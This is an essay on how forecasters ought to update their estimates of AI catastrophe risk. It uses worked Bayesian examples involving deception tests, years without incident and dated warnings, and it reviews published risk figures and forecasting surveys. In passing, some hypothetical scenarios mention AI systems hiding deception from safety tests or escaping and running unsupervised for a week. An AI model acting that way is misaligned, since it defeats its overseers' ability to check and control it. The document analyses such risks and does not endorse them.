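Suppose he would agree, if pressed, that such a test finds deception half the time if catastrophe is coming and a quarter of the time if it isn't. Starting from 10%, he should raise his estimate to 18.2% if the test finds deception and lower it to 6.9% if it doesn't. The overall chance of finding deception is 27.5%. If he updates only on clean results, his average estimate after a test is 0.725 × 6.9% + 0.275 × 10%, or 7.75%. So before anyone runs the test, he can expect his estimate to fall by 2.25 points on average.

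The worrier Carlsmith overheard in 2018 makes the opposite mistake, accepting empirical arguments only when they support concern. If this person counts only the alarming results, their average estimate after a test is 0.275 × 18.2% + 0.725 × 10%, or 12.25%. Colin and the worrier could read the same test reports for years and their estimates could still move steadily apart, with both citing real evidence for every change.

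If dangerous systems pass the tests exactly as often as safe ones, they also fail exactly as often, so a worrier who dismisses passes for this reason can't treat a failure as evidence of danger either. The worrier could more reasonably argue that dangerous systems pass almost as often as safe ones. If dangerous systems pass 99% of the time and safe ones 99.9%, a failure multiplies the odds of danger by ten and raises a credence of 10% to 53%, while a pass lowers it to 9.92%. Someone who reasons this way will look very like the worrier, because their estimate rises sharply after a failure and barely falls after a pass, but they do lower it after a pass.

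Ruth ignored both tests that Colin discussed, and she was entitled to. Her note said that she expected tests of this kind to find deception equally often whether or not catastrophe was coming. She may be wrong about that, but she would have ignored the results whichever way they came out. An observer who sees a forecaster dismiss evidence should therefore try to find out how the forecaster would have treated the opposite result.

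### How much a safe year should count

Colin's main argument is that earlier warnings came to nothing. Scott Alexander attacks this argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with a story about a patient and an experimental drug. The doctor says that nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor says the same about 250 mg and then 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander thinks opponents of SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the largest AI models, reasoned like the patient. They pointed out that people had also worried about models a tenth and a hundredth of the size, which turned out to be safe.

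His arithmetic comes from the Ukraine example, in which each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike under one theory and no chance under the other. The absence of a strike is 98% likely under the first theory and certain under the second, so each weapon that provokes no strike multiplies the odds on the first theory by 0.98. Three such weapons take even odds to 0.98³, or 0.94 to 1, which is a credence of 48.5%. Someone who dismissed the danger at that point would be treating three very weak pieces of evidence as a refutation.

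Now apply this to Colin. Suppose he says that if catastrophe is coming, each year's new models have a 2% chance of causing a disaster that everyone can see, and that otherwise they have none. Leaving the safety tests aside, these are the estimates that each forecaster's own numbers support:

| Quiet years so far | Published by both | Supported by Ruth's numbers | Supported by Colin's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
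| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 9.3% |

Colin's first cut was more than eight times too large. To justify it, he would have to think a visible disaster had a one-in-six chance of happening that year in a world heading for catastrophe. If he had also counted both safety tests, the alarming one would have outweighed the clean one, and he would have finished at 12%, higher than he began. People tend to overreact to weak signals, as Colin did.

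Ruth's estimate falls by as much as her numbers imply, but those numbers may be wrong. A critic may think that AI systems will escape about as often in worlds where everything turns out well as in worlds where it doesn't, in which case quiet years should hardly change her estimate. Because Ruth has given her numbers, the critic can identify the one they disagree about.

### Warnings that name a date

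Defenders of caution can take Alexander's point too far, because some warnings are much bolder than 2%. His own counterexample is a pundit who announces before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. If she gives this a 90% chance each time and you start with even odds between her view and one that makes it almost impossible, three Republican terms without a dictatorship should cut your credence in her view to 0.1%. The same arithmetic covers any repeated warning:

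| Chance of disaster that the warning gives each step | Credence in the warning after 1 safe step | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | almost zero |

Each row starts with even odds between the warning and the view that the steps are harmless. The important factor is how likely a disaster should have been by now according to the warning, which is easier to determine if the warning gave a date or a capability level.

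The warnings of September 2026 vary a lot in whether they include a probability, a time period or conditions. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post that set them off, in which Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His warning has a date but no probability. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave extinction a chance of more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

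If someone starts with even odds between each of these views and the view that there is no danger, ten safe years would lower their credence in Hubinger's view to about 47% (taking the figure as exactly 10%), and three safe years without regulation or a slowdown would lower their credence in Williams's view to 23%. Irving's figure has no deadline, so no particular year can count much against it. Williams's forecast no longer applies if governments act. Someone who groups all of these together in 2036 as "failed predictions of doom" will judge Hubinger too harshly and Williams too leniently.

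Capability levels work the same way as dates. If a researcher gives a 60% chance that the first AI system to pass some test will cause a disaster, and a system passes it harmlessly, the odds on the researcher's view fall by more than half. But the harmless result may be only weak evidence about more capable systems. Alexander stresses that the danger of AI should rise as systems improve, whereas the danger to democracy need not rise from one election to the next.

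Suppose the dangerous theory gives four successive generations of AI a 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4% chance of disaster. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the theory should still be 49% confident after three safe generations. But their estimate of the chance that the next generation causes a disaster should rise about eightfold, from 0.25% before the first generation to about 2% before the fourth.

### What caused a rise

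Suppose that in the fifth year a much more capable AI model comes out, as Ruth and Colin had both been 90% sure it would. Colin tries it and raises his risk estimate from 5.1% to 15%. Seeing something he considered 90% likely can raise his estimate to at most 5.1%/0.9, or 5.7%, so the model's arrival can't explain the change. If he says that something specific about the model frightened him, then that detail is the evidence, and he must have thought it at most 34% likely (5.1/15) before he saw it.

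Ruth barely changes her estimate when the model appears. A few months later, a system escapes and runs for a week, and she raises her estimate from 5.1% to 21%. Her increase is larger than Colin's, but her note implies that she had given the incident only a 4.8% chance of happening that year.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. A coherent credence has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling, so this change doesn't by itself show bias.

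Surprising AI progress could not explain the whole increase just by making the relevant kind of AI seem more likely to arrive by 2070. He had given that arrival a 65% probability. If the news of that year had made him certain of it, and nothing else had changed, his overall risk estimate would have risen from 5% to 5%/0.65, or 7.7%. To pass 10%, he also had to raise his estimate of the danger from such systems once they exist. If he left the 65% unchanged, that estimate had to rise from about 8% to more than 15%.

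Carlsmith attributes the rise in his estimate to realizing that 8% was too low, not to any particular discovery. The rise was therefore mostly a correction, and a single correction is poor evidence of a lasting bias. A lasting bias toward underestimating the risk would tend to produce more rises. His 2025 estimate, "double-digit", could mean 11% or 60%, and it had no 2070 deadline.

### One surprise counted many times

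A rise in someone's AI risk estimate is easier to judge if they also made dated forecasts of AI progress, since these record what they expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

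Todd, a writer on AI, himself underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem, on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI's solution to such a problem in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when this would happen was about 2054.

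Todd traces many of his own misses to a single cause, so counting up all these misses could overstate how biased forecasters are toward slow progress. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so he underestimated progress on several measures at once.

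Suppose a forecaster gives the two trends even odds and predicts the midpoint on five benchmarks. She has a 50% chance of being too slow on all five because the benchmarks share a cause. If they were independent, the chance would be 1 in 32. A biased forecaster would always be too slow, so five slow forecasts favour bias by 32 to 1 if the benchmarks are independent, but by only 2 to 1 if they share a cause. An observer who initially gave bias a 10% probability should raise it to 78% if the benchmarks are independent, but only to 18% if they share a cause.

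The 2022 tournament poses the same problem. Four of its settled questions concerned AI: scores on three benchmarks for language models, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6%. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities for each would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If they all reflected one surprise about how fast language models would improve, the ratio would be closer to 2.5 to 1.

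In the same tournament, the forecasters expected green technology to advance faster than it did, which counts against the idea that they always expect too little change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

Some forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario, in which AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. By early 2026, measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%.

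Still, a shared surprise is a good excuse only until people have had time to learn from it. Todd had corrected for the faster trend by the end of 2025. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median answers of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. By October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track.

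I think this later miss is better evidence of slow updating than any number of benchmarks that all beat the early 2025 forecasts at the same time. The faster trend was public by then, and the panel's forecasts almost ruled out its continuing. The 2022 tournament forecasts are also evidence of slow updating, because they were too low before the acceleration had begun. But they came from a different exercise, so the pattern is stronger evidence of slow updating by forecasters in general than by any one person.

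### Being slow on progress and being wrong about risk

None of these misses directly concerns catastrophe. Someone can badly underestimate AI's abilities and still be right that capable systems are safe. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so people who misjudged AI's abilities have sometimes still been right about its effects on the world.

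The panel's estimates of catastrophe, 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't, can be used to roughly convert an error about speed into an error about risk. Suppose the expert who gave the rapid scenario a 25% chance and catastrophe a 4% chance sees two years of startling results and raises the first figure to 60%. Her estimate of catastrophe should then rise to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2%, or 6.8%. Even if she became certain of the rapid scenario, it should rise only to 10%. If she announces 20% and cites only how quickly AI has improved, she has also changed her mind about how dangerous rapid progress is, and she should explain why.

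In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked the same panellists to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' larger increase makes sense if, as Todd found, they had further to catch up. But 70% of the superforecasters in the second survey expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, so expecting a larger impact doesn't necessarily mean being more afraid.

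### Published revisions of risk estimates

Estimates of the risk itself are harder to compare over time, because the people, the wording or the deadline usually change along with the number. The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. For one question, about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, also from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. A reader who saw the 14.4% one year and the 16.2% the next might report a rise in concern, even though both figures date from 2023. Comparing the 5% median with the 16.2% mean would make concern appear to have tripled.

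The wording of a question can affect estimates more than news does. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, reports that the expected date of human-level AI moved one to five decades earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which asked mostly identical questions. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the researchers' median dates for two similar-sounding milestones differed by more than 69 years. One question asked about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the other asked about the full automation of labour.

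Comparisons between different groups are even harder to interpret. The organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the 2023 extinction question, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this and the researchers' 16.2% to the audience's self-selection, changes to the question (an added word, and answer ranges instead of a blank space), and more than two years of AI progress. The survey can't show how much of the 34-point difference, if any, came from new evidence.

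Public statements by individuals are also hard to interpret because people choose when to make them. In the days after Coxon's post, several researchers publicly gave estimates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A burst of alarming numbers in one week shows that worried people were speaking up, but it isn't evidence that anyone had updated unless we know what the same people believed in August.

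Two reports of one person's view can differ enough to look like a revision. Maxwell's article reported that Hubinger gave a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone at some point in the future without proper safeguards. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* puts the estimate at more than 10% within the next decade and doesn't mention the condition about safeguards. Both accounts date from the autumn of 2026. If they had been published a year apart, a reader might have concluded that Hubinger had become much more alarmed.

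Two genuine, dated statements from the same person may reveal little about how their risk estimate has changed. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of "doom" as 46%, but warns that the people on its list use the word for different outcomes. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano said in September 2026 that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The word "now" suggests that he has changed his mind about timing. But the 46% has no deadline in the list and the later statement has no number, so his overall estimate could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.
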